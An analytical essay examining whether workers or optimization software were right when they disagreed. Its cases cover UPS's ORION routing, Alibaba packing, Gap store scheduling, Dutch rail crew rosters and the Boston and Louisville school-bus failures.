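Agencies can also waste money by sending the wrong trips to taxis. If the last passenger on a route adds an hour of van time at \$42 and a taxi costs \$20, the agency should offer the taxi. Gupta and colleagues estimated that choosing trips this way would save Metro Mobility about \$120 to \$180 a day per contractor if half of the offers worked out. A trip that can be combined efficiently with others should stay on the van, even if a taxi would cost less than the average van trip. According to Uber, Washington's transit authority selects trips at random, apart from criteria such as pickup time and trip length.

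Boston's staff used to spend hours choosing the trips manually on spreadsheets. *Boston's MBTA, AlphaRoute Redefine Paratransit Efficiency with NDSP Optimization Breakthrough* (Roman, 2025) reports that a tool from AlphaRoute now does this in minutes. An agency official described the old process as slow and inefficient, so in this case the agency recognized a problem itself. The problem was easy to notice because the process took up the staff's own time.

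Roman also reports an average net saving of \$22.88 per outsourced trip in 2024. This figure appears to come from comparing the costs of outside providers with those of the agency's own vans. If outside providers are cheaper, even a random choice of trips would save money. To measure the tool's effect, the agency would have to compare the tool's choices with those staff would have made for the same day. The article also announces an award that the magazine gave to the agency and the company, so it is not a neutral evaluation.

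### A dispute over settings in Pinellas County

PSTA, the transit authority in Pinellas County, Florida, replaced its paratransit software in 2021. The Tampa Bay Guardian's *PSTA's paratransit software plagued with problems, may never work properly* quotes a report by David Rishel, a consultant to the agency, who found that the new program from Spare Labs scheduled trips less efficiently than the old one. Rishel estimated that this probably cost an extra \$1,000 to \$1,500 a day.

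PSTA and its contractor tried setting the software to use fewer routes. On-time performance fell from the 90% range to between 70 and 80%, too low to comply with the ADA, so the agency chose the more expensive schedules. If this account is right, the agency understood that it was paying more for the on-time performance the ADA required.

PSTA seems to have had less trouble seeing the problem than getting its vendor, Spare, to fix it. The agency's tender had required that staff be able to reassign any trip by hand, but Rishel wrote that Spare was absolutely committed to making manual dispatching unnecessary. PSTA held weekly 90-minute meetings about the open issues, without a formal agenda or deadlines.

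The Guardian was critical of the purchase, and its account of Rishel's findings is second-hand. Rishel wrote the report in September 2021, and PSTA didn't stop using the old vendor's system until that December, so some of the faults may have been temporary. The Guardian's own measure is less convincing. It found that Uber and Lyft trips per trip by PSTA's dedicated vans rose from 0.87 to 1.34 after the switch, and suspected poor scheduling. Spare's chief executive replied that riders prefer a service they don't have to book a day ahead, which would produce the same increase.

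### Did software make the waste harder to see?

PSTA could judge its new software because it had recently used something else. Metro Mobility and the Washington contractor had no such comparison until researchers made one. This probably explains more of the difference between them than staff skill does. A schedule that wastes 5% of its hours looks much like one that doesn't, and the Minnesota researchers sometimes let a computer run for three hours on a single route to find an improvement. Manual schedulers could not have done that calculation, so an agency that can't find the 5% today has not necessarily lost an ability it once had.

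In the 2008 follow-up study, 49 of the 54 agencies that answered the question said that dispatchers revised automatically created routes by hand before using them. This is evidence that staff still checked the software's output, but the survey had no question about whether their changes helped. The survey is also about two decades old, and dispatchers have less opportunity to make such changes when software re-optimizes routes continuously.

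Software could still have made agencies worse at spotting waste in ways these studies would miss. None of them tested whether people who learned to schedule by hand are better at spotting a bad route than people who have only used software. They also took the requested trips and promised times as given, so an agency could fix every problem they found and still not know whether Einstein is right that the larger waste is in the design of the service.

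## When delivery and warehouse workers override the software, who is right?

Delivery drivers drive the routes their software plans, so they are in a good position to notice a bad plan. An override, in which a worker chooses to depart from what the software prescribes, can reveal that the worker knows something the model lacks. But people also override software out of habit, to save effort, or because they have misjudged the situation, and a record of the changed route doesn't show which reason applied.

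### How UPS made its routes usable

The American parcel carrier UPS was planning its routes systematically by the 1970s. An industrial engineer joined all the streets in a small area into one continuous "base route" that kept travel short, reached businesses early in the day and avoided traffic. Drivers roughly followed it, using their judgment to adapt it to the day's packages. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes how the company handed most of that judgment to ORION, a program that orders each driver's 140 to 160 daily stops.

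Before any driver had to use the first version, a UPS team of engineers, operations researchers and operations staff followed its routes in a car. After several months, they concluded that drivers would not be able to use the routes. The routes changed too much from day to day and ignored how the van was loaded, so drivers would have wasted time looking for packages. The routes also put deliveries to businesses near the end of the day, when drivers were supposed to be collecting packages there. Some customers weren't where the map showed them. UPS stopped the tests and gave the team 12 months to prove the idea or shut the project down.

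The team discovered that after about a century of deliveries, UPS had few rules for what made a good route. To find out, they spent months building routes by hand for a single delivery area around Lancaster, Pennsylvania. They eventually decided to put the base route into the model. Each customer $i$ has an earliest and a latest preferred position on the route, $L_i$ and $U_i$, which come from the delivery history. If the customer's actual position $D_i$ falls outside that range, the program adds a penalty:

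$$c_i^-\max(0,\,L_i-D_i)+c_i^+\max(0,\,D_i-U_i).$$

Suppose a customer has usually been between third and tenth on the route. Moving that customer to twelfth adds $2c_i^+$ to the route's cost, and the program will do so only if the move saves more than that elsewhere. The team also added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets, because both make accidents more likely.

The team worked out what the first model lacked partly by building routes themselves, which is some evidence that practice helps people question an objective. But they didn't need years of driving to do it, and much of what they added came from the engineers' base routes.

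With these changes, ORION adjusted the base route better than drivers did on average. In one example it saved 30 miles, partly by visiting two neighborhoods once each instead of twice, as the driver had. The software also led a manager to question an old practice. In October 2007, UPS's vice president for industrial engineering stopped a demonstration ride halfway through to ask whether the company had spent years telling its drivers to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it.

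UPS put the cost of ORION at \$295 million and its savings by December 2015 at \$320 million. It expected to save \$300 million to \$400 million a year once all 55,000 of its US drivers were using the program. It also expected its drivers to cover 100 million fewer miles a year, or about 7 fewer miles per driver per working day. All five authors worked for UPS and were preparing for a prize competition, but a finance unit with no stake in the project verified the savings.

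Holland and colleagues admit that ORION misses things a person would easily notice and that some drivers can do better. Holland told Dataversity that UPS encourages drivers to do what they believe is right when the algorithm falls short. So the software was right more often than the drivers, but only after UPS rebuilt it around a pattern drivers already followed.

### Predicting drivers instead of shortening routes

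Amazon went further in treating its drivers as experts. In 2021 it ran a research competition with MIT's Center for Transportation & Logistics because drivers often departed from its computed routes. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021) quotes Amazon's explanation that drivers know which roads are hard to navigate, where they can park and which stops are convenient to serve together, all of which existing models failed to capture.

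The organizers gave entrants past routes by experienced drivers, according to *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022). Of the 229 teams that entered, 48 qualified to submit a final model. These teams had to predict the order of drivers' stops on 3,072 hidden routes. A shorter route improved a team's score only if it was closer to what the driver had done.

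This made the driver right by definition. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) objects that the competition left out the total cost of a route, one of the industry's main objectives. In an example from Amazon's data, a routing program and a driver chose different routes for the same deliveries. If a driver's route takes five minutes longer, the extra time is worth it for easier parking or a safer street, but the driver may have gained nothing from it.

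It is also unclear whose choices the teams were predicting, because drivers had started from Amazon's computed routes, which the company didn't release. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* suggests that Amazon's algorithms probably set the overall shape of a route, while drivers made local changes. One team's report, *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023), says that most drivers follow the navigation Amazon gives them. A model trained on this data would have learned partly from drivers and partly from Amazon's existing software.

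### Workers who wanted bigger boxes

Software at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba told warehouse workers what to put in each box and in what order, with the aim of filling boxes as completely as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time.

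They distinguish two causes. In an information deviation, the worker knows something the program doesn't and finds a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the instructions would work, but the worker can't or doesn't want to follow them exactly. A worker who has to turn six items the right way to close a small box may use a larger one instead.

The researchers wrote a new algorithm that predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. They tested it in a large field experiment at Alibaba that randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. For the targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced switching to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%.

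Under the original objective, switching to a larger box was a mistake because it left more empty space. But the company saved time by planning for many of these switches. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) reports that larger boxes may cost more in material but save more through fewer delays, and that the algorithm could save Alibaba over \$2.6 million a year. The workers hadn't necessarily found better ways to pack, but their switches showed that an objective based on box volume didn't account for how hard the instructions were to follow.

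### Two experiments with car parts

An American car-parts retailer tested its merchants' overrides by randomly ignoring some of them. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a tool that recommended removing products from particular stores, which merchants could override to keep a product. For each of 4,397 products, the firm followed the tool in a random 15% of the affected stores and the merchants in the rest. The researchers then compared profits after subtracting the cost of holding unsold stock.

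Overall, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They lost money on mature and declining products but increased profits on products whose sales were still growing. This may be because a new product has too little sales history for the tool to judge it well, while a merchant may know that more cars will soon need the part. Merchants may also have defended old products out of attachment.

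A merchant might reasonably object that a slow-selling part brings in customers who then buy something else, and that the part's own profit figure leaves out those purchases. The researchers found the same pattern in a check designed to avoid products that might affect each other's sales, which makes it less likely that the merchants were successfully pursuing a broader commercial goal.

A later field experiment in a very similar business found the opposite overall result. Kesavan and colleagues (2025), whose work appears in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, let people at an American car-parts chain adjust the forecasts used by its inventory algorithm. This increased profits by 4.92% on average. The gains were largest for products with high margins, products with little historical data, and products from large suppliers.

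The two results conflict less than they appear to. In the earlier experiment, merchants replaced the algorithm's decision with their own, while in the later one, people changed an input and the algorithm still decided how much to stock. In both, people were more useful where data was scarce.

The later experiment also found that forecast accuracy alone was a poor guide to whether an adjustment helped. Suppose the retailer loses \$40 of profit when it is one part short and \$2 for each extra part. An employee who always forecasts three parts too many will look inaccurate but cost the retailer at most \$6 each time, while a forecast one part too low costs it \$40.

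People with good information can also make bad overrides. The same introduction describes experiments in which Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to take a fixed weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's. Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100, and a manager who knows about a street festival expects 140. An equal average gives 120, which is too low if the manager is right. The next week the algorithm forecasts 100 again, and the manager expects 140 on a hunch. The average is still 120, which is too high if the algorithm is right. Both orders would count against the manager, even though the manager knew something important in the first week. Participants did better when the researchers told them which inputs the algorithm considered.

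### One ordering habit, two interpretations

The evidence is more favorable to the supermarket managers in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, by van Donselaar and colleagues (2010). Their software recommended orders that minimized costs, but they regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The study used data on orders, shipments and sales for 19,417 item-store combinations across five stores.

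The researchers concluded that managers were improving on the software by considering the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from better-stocked shelves, both of which the software left out of its calculations. For example, bringing a delivery forward can spare employees from unpacking boxes when the store is full of customers. It can also mean holding stock for longer, which looks wasteful if the software counts only the cost of inventory.

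*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), the abstract of a talk about another field experiment, describes store managers who delayed recommended orders or rushed to order when the software recommended nothing, and attributes both to behavioral bias. Some of these managers may have been doing the same thing as the supermarket managers, for equally good reasons, or they may just have been ordering badly. The timing of the orders alone can't show which, because a manager who orders early to protect the staff's Saturday leaves the same record as one who orders early out of anxiety.

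The supermarket study is also limited because it inferred managers' priorities from statistical patterns in their orders, without randomly assigning some stores to follow the software. The experiments at Alibaba and the car-parts retailer provide stronger evidence of how much overrides hurt performance, but not of why people made them.

### Couriers who preferred the next street

The evidence least favorable to drivers comes from Shanghai. In *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025) used six months of data on 1.4 million deliveries. They trained a model to predict travel times, computed the fastest order of stops and compared it with the order couriers had chosen.

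Couriers chose the computed next stop 47% of the time, and less than 30% of the time when 14 or more packages remained. They preferred nearby stops even when this made the whole route longer. The median route had a predicted travel time 54% longer than the computed one. Couriers also usually took longer than predicted to complete their chosen routes, so they don't seem to have been avoiding traffic missing from the model.

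Experience made little difference to the typical route. The median route took 54% longer than the computed time for experienced couriers and 55% longer for inexperienced ones, although the worst routes were much worse among the inexperienced. But "experienced" meant only that the courier had worked for more than 11 days, which is probably too short a time to learn when each shop on a route closes.

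These may not have been overrides, because the couriers may never have seen a route like the computed one. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul didn't know what navigation tools the couriers used. The benchmark also counted only travel time. The researchers considered whether couriers were minimizing distance instead and found broadly similar results, but they didn't test whether couriers were trying to arrive when someone was home.

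### A longer route that costs less

In most of these disputes, who is right depends on what the scorer counts. For example, a driver might have 100 parcels, some for an apartment building where few people are home in the morning. The software sends the driver there at 10 a.m. because the building is on the way. The driver goes at 5 p.m. instead, which adds 20 minutes to the route but results in fewer failed deliveries, each of which would take another 6 minutes of paid time the next day.

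| | Software's route | Driver's route |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first day | 480 minutes | 500 minutes |
| Failed deliveries | 8 | 3 |
| Time for second attempts | 48 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Total time | 528 minutes | 518 minutes |

The software's objective includes only the first row, so it scores the override as a 20-minute error, even though the override saves 10 minutes overall. The detour adds 20 minutes and prevents five failed deliveries, so the driver is right whenever a failed delivery adds more than 4 minutes. If the company disciplines drivers for poor scores, it will discourage this driver from making a useful correction.

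A company could test who is right by randomly choosing each morning whether the driver takes the software's route or their own, and loading the van to suit it. It would then compare the total paid time on each, including second delivery attempts. Simply comparing days when drivers override with days when they don't would be misleading, because they may override more on difficult days. Li and Phillips found that drivers delivering for a soft drink company were more likely to leave the planned sequence and add distance when they had more customers to visit.

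The company would also need to compare the routes for long enough. If parcels fail independently at the rates in the example, about four days on each route would usually be enough to show that the driver's route has fewer failures, but showing that the reduction is large enough to pay for the extra 20 minutes would take about 29 days on each. A driver could be right for years without being able to prove it convincingly.

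Failure records can also be false. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (2026) examines drivers who enter fake remarks about failed deliveries. If the driver in the example dislikes the software's route and invents failures on it, the comparison will favor the driver. The company would have to check the records against the van's location and ask customers what happened.

Even accurate outcome data can't determine how much each outcome should count. Suppose the driver's detour saves no paid time but spares five people a trip to a collection point. The company can count those trips, but it still has to decide whether its customers' time belongs in the objective.

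Researchers in other fields have evaluated overrides by their outcomes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it. A court that looked only at the average might ban all overrides, including those that corrected real mistakes. But the results also depend on which outcome the researchers measure, so a judge pursuing a different legitimate aim could look inaccurate.

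### What happens when a model learns the habit?

A company that believes its workers know something useful can try to build that knowledge into its software. Van Donselaar and colleagues turned the supermarket managers' behavior into a rule for adjusting automated orders. The rule could apply the managers' idea more consistently than they did, and it outperformed them.

*Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) takes a more general approach. A routing program usually starts with the cost of each road and looks for the cheapest route. Inverse optimization starts with a route that an expert chose, $\hat{x}$, and looks for costs that would make it the best choice:

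$$C_\theta(\hat{x}) \le C_\theta(x)\quad\text{for every possible route }x.$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of penalties the program estimates. If drivers regularly accept a three-minute detour to avoid a street, the program can infer that using the street carries a hidden penalty equivalent to at least three minutes. Drivers aren't perfectly consistent, so the program finds the penalties that fit their choices as closely as possible. This can capture some tacit knowledge without anyone having to explain it.

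A model that learns drivers' habits may not capture the reasons for them. UPS drivers knew to avoid a school when it was letting students out. Suppose a model learns this detour and the school later closes. A driver who knows why the detour exists can drop it the next day. The model will keep sending drivers around the empty building, and if they obey, their routes will look like new evidence that the street is worth avoiding.

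People keep outdated habits too, as the UPS vice president realized. A company can also check whether streets are still worth avoiding by measuring traffic on them or occasionally sending a van down one. At UPS, planners could change the preferred positions that ORION had taken from past deliveries. They also used ORION's routes to improve the base routes, which produced further savings.

Those planners had worked with the older system, so they had some idea of what the base routes were for. Their successors may be less involved in the underlying decisions. Jack Levis of UPS told Esri that a person still decided which van would carry each package, but that UPS was working on using ORION for that decision too. If a model's users no longer make the choices it learned from, they will need another way to find out when those choices have stopped making sense.

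### Has anyone watched for long enough?

None of these studies both followed workers for long enough and took the measurements needed to show whether the ability to question the software's objectives declined. The Shanghai data covered only six months, and the Alibaba experiment measured box switching and packing time rather than what workers understood about packing. ORION's rollout lasted from 2008 to 2016, but Holland and colleagues report changes in costs and did not test what drivers knew about good routes before and after.

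INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomized experiment with nearly 6,000 shoppers for the grocery delivery company Instacart. Algorithmic guidance improved productivity and service quality, and workers' experience strongly affected who benefited. The experiment doesn't establish whether people who start out with such guidance will gain the same kind of experience.

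*Algorithm Aversion*, a study of ridesharing drivers, found that they were less likely to follow a recommendation about where to go when it conflicted with their own experience of that place and time. Drivers who have always followed the recommendations will have fewer conflicting experiences, so they may not challenge even a poor recommendation.

UPS would be a good place to study whether workers lose the ability to question the software's objectives, because ORION, its routing software, reached drivers gradually. About 1,700 were using it in 2012, 20,000 in 2014 and 55,000 in 2016. Researchers could compare drivers who had planned their own routes with drivers hired after ORION arrived, matching them for years of service as closely as possible. Both groups would review routes deliberately planned without an important goal, such as reaching shops before they close. The researchers would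 record who objected and whether they could explain what was missing.

UPS may also already have useful records, because ORION's users could press a key to send a route to the operations research group with questions or concerns. Researchers could sort those messages into reports of bad data and challenges to ORION's objectives, then see whether the challenges became rarer as people with manual routing experience left. A decline could also mean that UPS had fixed the problems, so the researchers would need to know how many of the earlier challenges had been right.

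## When scheduling software pursued the wrong goal, who noticed?

UPS found the faults in its first routing model by following the model's routes in a car before any driver had to use them. Four other organizations found out later: Gap through a field experiment, the Dutch railways through a strike, Boston's school district through a parents' revolt, and Louisville's through a disastrous first day of school. It isn't obvious that the goal was wrong in all four of these cases, or that anyone had understood the goal better before the software arrived.

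### Staffing a shop by last year's sales

Staffing software for shops starts from a forecast. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual method. A retailer's finance department takes a store's sales or customer traffic from the same week a year earlier and adjusts the figure for trends and weather. The company converts this forecast into hours of labor, which the software assigns to employees based on their availability, starting with full-time staff.

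The schedule follows expected demand, so part-timers' hours keep changing. At the Gap clothing stores in the study, the standard deviation of an employee's weekly hours was 71% of that employee's average. For someone averaging 18 hours a week, that is almost 13 hours.

The method's mistakes can also be hard to detect. Suppose a store needs an hour of labor for every \$125 of sales. In one week last year, customers would have bought \$50,000 of clothes, but the store had too few staff to serve them and sold \$45,000. This year's forecast for that week is therefore \$45,000, so the store gets 360 hours of labor instead of the 400 it needs. It is short of staff again and sells \$45,000, which makes the forecast look perfect. Williams and colleagues think this loop occurs at real retailers, and an analyst who judged the software by the accuracy of its forecasts would miss it.

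Gap agreed to test a different approach after its head of human resources, Eric Severson, argued for the experiment. It ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago. Nineteen stores made the changes and nine served as controls. The researchers assigned 25 of the stores at random, while the other three had helped to develop the changes and stayed in the treatment group. All of Gap's US stores already had to post schedules two weeks ahead and stop using on-call shifts, so the experiment measured the effect of five further changes:

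- Employees could swap shifts through an app.
- Managers made the store's shifts start and end at more regular times.
- They tried to give each employee the same days and times every week.
- They offered a core group of part-timers a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours a week.
- Thirteen stores that looked understaffed at certain times got extra staff for those times.

The software kept producing schedules as before, and managers in the treatment stores usually overrode some or all of them.

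Schedules became only slightly steadier. Managers and employees changed 41% of shifts after the schedule was posted, compared with 46% in stores and weeks without the new practices. Even so, Williams and colleagues estimated that median sales rose by 7% and sales per hour of labor by 5%. They estimated the additional revenue at \$2.9 million over 35 weeks, compared with \$31,200 spent on extra staff. The \$2.9 million is revenue rather than profit, and they didn't count the time managers spent on the changes.

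*Doing Well by Doing Good*, a later paper on the experiment, uses an intent-to-treat analysis, which compares stores by the group they were assigned to, whether or not their managers carried out the changes. In that analysis, sales rose by about 3% and labor fell by about 2%, so productivity rose by about 5%. The two sales figures measure slightly different things, but the smaller one is safer to rely on.

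The extra staff could have produced some of the gain even without steadier schedules. They cost \$2,400 at each of the 13 stores, enough to pay for 240 hours at \$10 an hour. At the stores' average of \$125 in sales per hour, those hours would bring in \$30,000, about a fifth of the \$153,000 the researchers first estimated each store had gained. The share could be larger, because the extra people worked when the stores most needed them.

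### Gap's managers already knew

Gap's store managers noticed something was wrong without an experiment. In the first interviews, they complained that headquarters gave them too few hours. The software treated employees as interchangeable, so it might assign someone who didn't know the stock to the fitting rooms. Managers fixed the schedules by hand, and headquarters didn't record the time this took. At one large store, scheduling went from three days a week to four hours once most shifts repeated.

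According to the researchers' early notes, headquarters trusted the software more than it trusted the managers. Some people there dismissed the complaints as "emotional scheduling", a phrase that scheduling software vendors promoted. The researchers heard the phrase less often by the end of the study.

Much of the instability had causes other than customers or the software. Changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Managers blamed headquarters for much of the rest, because it kept changing deliveries, promotions and executives' visits after they had posted their schedules. A better objective function would not have stopped one store from getting 11 boxes when it expected 250, or another from spending 70 hours preparing for a visit that never happened.

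In response, Gap began offering existing staff more hours before hiring new people. But it also cut the required notice from two weeks to ten days, except where San Francisco law required two weeks. Near the end of the experiment, it gave more weight to staying within the payroll budget when it evaluated managers. Even good evidence that an objective is costing a company money may not be enough to change it.

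Williams and colleagues do not report how well headquarters understood these costs before it had the software. Their evidence shows that people in the stores, one level below those who set the labor budgets, knew about them.

### A strike over monotonous trains

At Netherlands Railways, planners scheduled drivers and conductors mainly by hand until 2000, when the company began using a program called TURNI. Abbink, Fischetti and colleagues (2004), in *Reinventing Crew Scheduling at Netherlands Railways*, explain how it works. A duty is one person's work for a day. The program generates millions of possible duties and chooses a set of them that covers every trip:

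$$\text{minimize } \sum_d c_d x_d \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_d a_{td}\,x_d \ge 1 \ \text{ for every trip } t.$$

Here $x_d$ is 1 if the plan uses duty $d$ and 0 if it doesn't, $a_{td}$ is 1 if duty $d$ includes trip $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $c_d$ is the duty's cost. A typical workday had about 14,000 trips and needed more than 1,000 duties for drivers alone. The main aim was to use as few duties as possible. There were also other constraints, including on the average length of duties at each depot.

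To make trains more punctual, management drew up scheduling rules under which crews would work fewer routes and normally change trains only at their meal break, so that one late train would delay fewer others. The rules became infamous as the "Church Circles". The unions took part in the preparations, and no obstacles seemed to remain.

Early in 2001 the drivers and conductors saw the details and went on strike for several days. Their main complaint was monotony, because the new duties sent them up and down the same lines. The rules also concentrated the worst work in a few places, such as the depot in The Hague, which had to staff an entire line through Zoetermeer where passengers were often aggressive. Some employees also suspected that management was preparing to privatize unprofitable lines.

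In April the two sides agreed that the rules would take effect in June as planned, but that the works council, which represents employees, could develop an alternative. The project team talked to 700 employees and then invited 300, selected at random, to a series of two-day conferences. Hundreds of times, analysts turned the participants' preferences into parameters, ran TURNI and brought back the results.

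The alternative they settled on, "Sharing Sweet & Sour", required depots to share the pleasant and unpleasant work more fairly, and it put a number on monotony:

$$\text{repetition} = \frac{\text{routes in the duty}}{\text{different routes in the duty}}.$$

A driver who makes 12 trips in a day on the same two routes has a repetition score of 6. If the 12 trips cover five different routes, the score is 2.4. The new rules required an average score below 2.7 across the company and below 3.0 at each depot.

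This did not make the schedules more expensive. In the 2004 timetable, work grew by 3.2% but the number of duties by only 1.2%. Management gave back some of the saving to make the schedules more acceptable to crews, which left about \$4.8 million a year, or 1.2% of personnel costs. Punctuality rose from about 80% to 85% after the new rules began in December 2002, although newer trains and better track maintenance contributed. Four of the five authors had ties to the railway, TURNI's developer or the consultants on the project, so they had an interest in its success.

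The new objective still left something out. Traffic controllers complained that the more varied duties were harder to rebuild when something disrupted the trains.

The company had probably not forgotten how to make a good schedule, because its planners had scheduled by hand until the year before the strike. The old duties must have been more varied, since crews complained about losing the variety. But the planners may never have aimed for variety. It could have been a by-product of how they worked, in which case nobody would have thought to write it down as a requirement.

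The main mistake was also in management's rule rather than the software's search. Crews would presumably have hated the same rule if planners had applied it by hand. The software then helped to correct the mistake, because the replacement rules were nearly impossible to apply efficiently without it. Abbink and colleagues also count the company's lower dependence on its planners' experience and craftsmanship as an advantage. Relying less on them could eventually make it harder for the planning office to spot a bad rule, though crews would still notice a monotonous day. The new requirement was still in place two decades later, when van Rossum, Dollevoet and Huisman (2022) studied how to divide the work fairly between depots under these rules.

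### Boston's new school day

Boston's public schools ran a national competition in the winter of 2016 for a better way to plan their bus routes and start times. A team from MIT won, and its algorithm cut the bus fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. The 74, an education news site, reported that ten employees had previously spent 3,000 hours on work that the program did in 30 minutes.

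Changing school start times offered larger savings. A bus can serve several schools in a morning if they open at different times, so start times largely determine how many buses a district needs. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sebastien Martin built a second model to choose the times. The district wanted teenagers to start later, because early starts deprive them of sleep, and it didn't want young children to get home too late.

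Boston's School Committee approved the reform in December 2017, and the district published new times for its schools. Many younger children would have had to start much earlier. Their parents protested, and the district dropped the new times before the month was over.

Parents arrange their jobs and childcare around school start times, so changing them affects more than sleep and bus costs. Opponents of similar changes in other communities raised concerns about after-school activities, transportation and mealtimes, according to K-12 Dive. A model that scores only the finished timetable will also give two plans the same score if they use the same number of buses and give teenagers the same amount of sleep, even if one changes start times at ten schools and the other at a hundred.

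Bertsimas told K-12 Dive that "when your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture". This is a little unfair to the parents, because the disruption to thousands of families' days is part of the big picture. But he also had a point. The three researchers argued in their 2019 paper on the method that districts usually set start times ad hoc, which can be expensive, inequitable and bad for students' health. Defenders of the Boston plan also said the old timetable had given white and better-off students more of the convenient times, and that the new one shared them more evenly.

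If they were right, the model exposed an unfair objective that the district had been following without stating it. Families with inconvenient times under the old timetable had not forced the district to change them, while those who stood to lose under the new one forced a change within weeks. This difference may reflect who had the time and influence to protest more than which timetable was worse.

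Boston is weak evidence that software pursued a wrong goal. Parents noticed a real drawback, but the plan's withdrawal does not show that this drawback outweighed the benefits. A trade-off curve could have shown how many schools had to change their start times for each bus saved, but the district would still have had to decide whose mornings to disrupt. There is also no sign that the district understood the problem better when it set start times without the model.

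The district kept working with the MIT team on its buses. Bertsimas's company, Dynamic Ideas, was soon in talks with almost 30 other districts that wanted similar help, according to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*. Its school bus business became AlphaRoute, which now also helps Boston's transit authority choose which paratransit trips to assign to taxis. John Hanlon, who had been the Boston schools' chief operating officer, became chief executive of AlphaRoute, whose customers included Louisville.

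### Louisville's first day of school

On August 9, 2023, the last student in Jefferson County Public Schools, which serves Louisville, Kentucky, got home at 10 p.m. Blad (2023) reported in *A District's Bus 'Disaster' Highlights a Nationwide Driver Shortage* that the district canceled six days of classes.

The district hired an outside firm, Prismatic Services, to find out what had gone wrong. The firm's *Phase 1 Report*, which draws on 101 interviews, describes three difficult changes the district tried to make on the same day. Because it was short of bus drivers, it had asked AlphaRoute to redesign its routes. It moved many schools to new start times so that each bus could make more runs. It also introduced a school-choice plan that, by one staff estimate, would have needed 100 additional routes by itself. The district had used 770 routes in the 2021–22 school year. A draft from January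 2023 used about 570 buses.

AlphaRoute sent the district a spreadsheet asking for its objective, constraints and parameters. The district replied that its main objective was to increase efficiency to improve students' experience, with later starts for older students, less crowded buses and shorter rides. In its notes, AlphaRoute reduced this to using fewer buses and moving certain kinds of school to certain start times. Prismatic Services complained that the notes left out crowding and long rides, though AlphaRoute did set lower caps on how many older students could share a bus.

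The parameters changed as well:

| Parameter | District's answer | AlphaRoute's later note |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Time for each student to board or get off | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the opening bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Longest ride | 60 minutes had been the target, but the driver shortage had extended it | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |

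For a bus that picks up 50 students at 10 stops, the district's figures give a stopping and boarding time of $10\times60 + 50\times10 = 1{,}100$ seconds, or about 18 minutes. AlphaRoute's figures give 550 seconds, or about 9. If the district was right, a bus making three such runs in a morning would finish the third about 27 minutes late. The district had 358 buses making three runs each morning, and its main start times were an hour apart.

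The spreadsheet doesn't show whether the district was right. Prismatic Services thinks the question marks mean that the person who filled in the answers didn't know what the district's buses did. Someone could have found out by riding a bus and timing it.

AlphaRoute also seems to have planned for every student eligible for a bus, without estimates of how many would ride. A planner who knows that only half of a high school's eligible students take the bus can assign 100 of them to a bus with room for 50 and free up another bus. Prismatic Services points to Anne Arundel County in Maryland, which has slightly more eligible students than Louisville and covers a larger area. The county studied actual ridership and managed with 519 buses, while Louisville needed more than 550. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the failure was avoidable despite the driver shortage.

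The new timetable did poorly even on one of the district's stated aims, with 28 of the 62 middle and high schools still starting before 8:30. Prismatic Services looked at a map and found a high school that started at 7:40 near three elementary schools that started at 9:40. Two of those elementary schools together used 23 buses in the morning, as many as the high school, so the district could perhaps have swapped their times. The auditors didn't recompute the routes, and the swap might have caused trouble elsewhere. But nobody at the district or AlphaRoute appears to have checked for such swaps.

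### Who warned Louisville?

The district had nine route coordinators whose job included building routes, but it largely kept them out of the planning. Some staff told Prismatic Services that the transportation specialists lacked experience or would not be objective. Two officials outside the department, one of whom had once worked there, dealt with AlphaRoute instead.

The coordinators first saw the routes in mid-July and found buses that would arrive late, runs that were too long and students whom the plan had left out. They worked 35 days straight to try to fix the problems. In a survey for the audit, 77% of school principals recalled having many concerns when they first saw the routes. They answered months after the failure, so hindsight may have inflated that figure. But a few days before school opened, district leaders already had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses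 to be 20 to 30 minutes late.

The Kentucky education department had warned the district even earlier, recommending in 2020 that it include its transportation staff in discussions about school choice. The district does not seem to have done so.

AlphaRoute disputes much of this account. According to Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024), the company says it delivered a final plan in May and that the district then asked for an entirely new one using new data. Prismatic's lead auditor replied that the May files were incomplete and that AlphaRoute had shared them so staff could look at bus stops. AlphaRoute accused Prismatic of a conflict of interest because Prismatic also works with school districts on bus routing.

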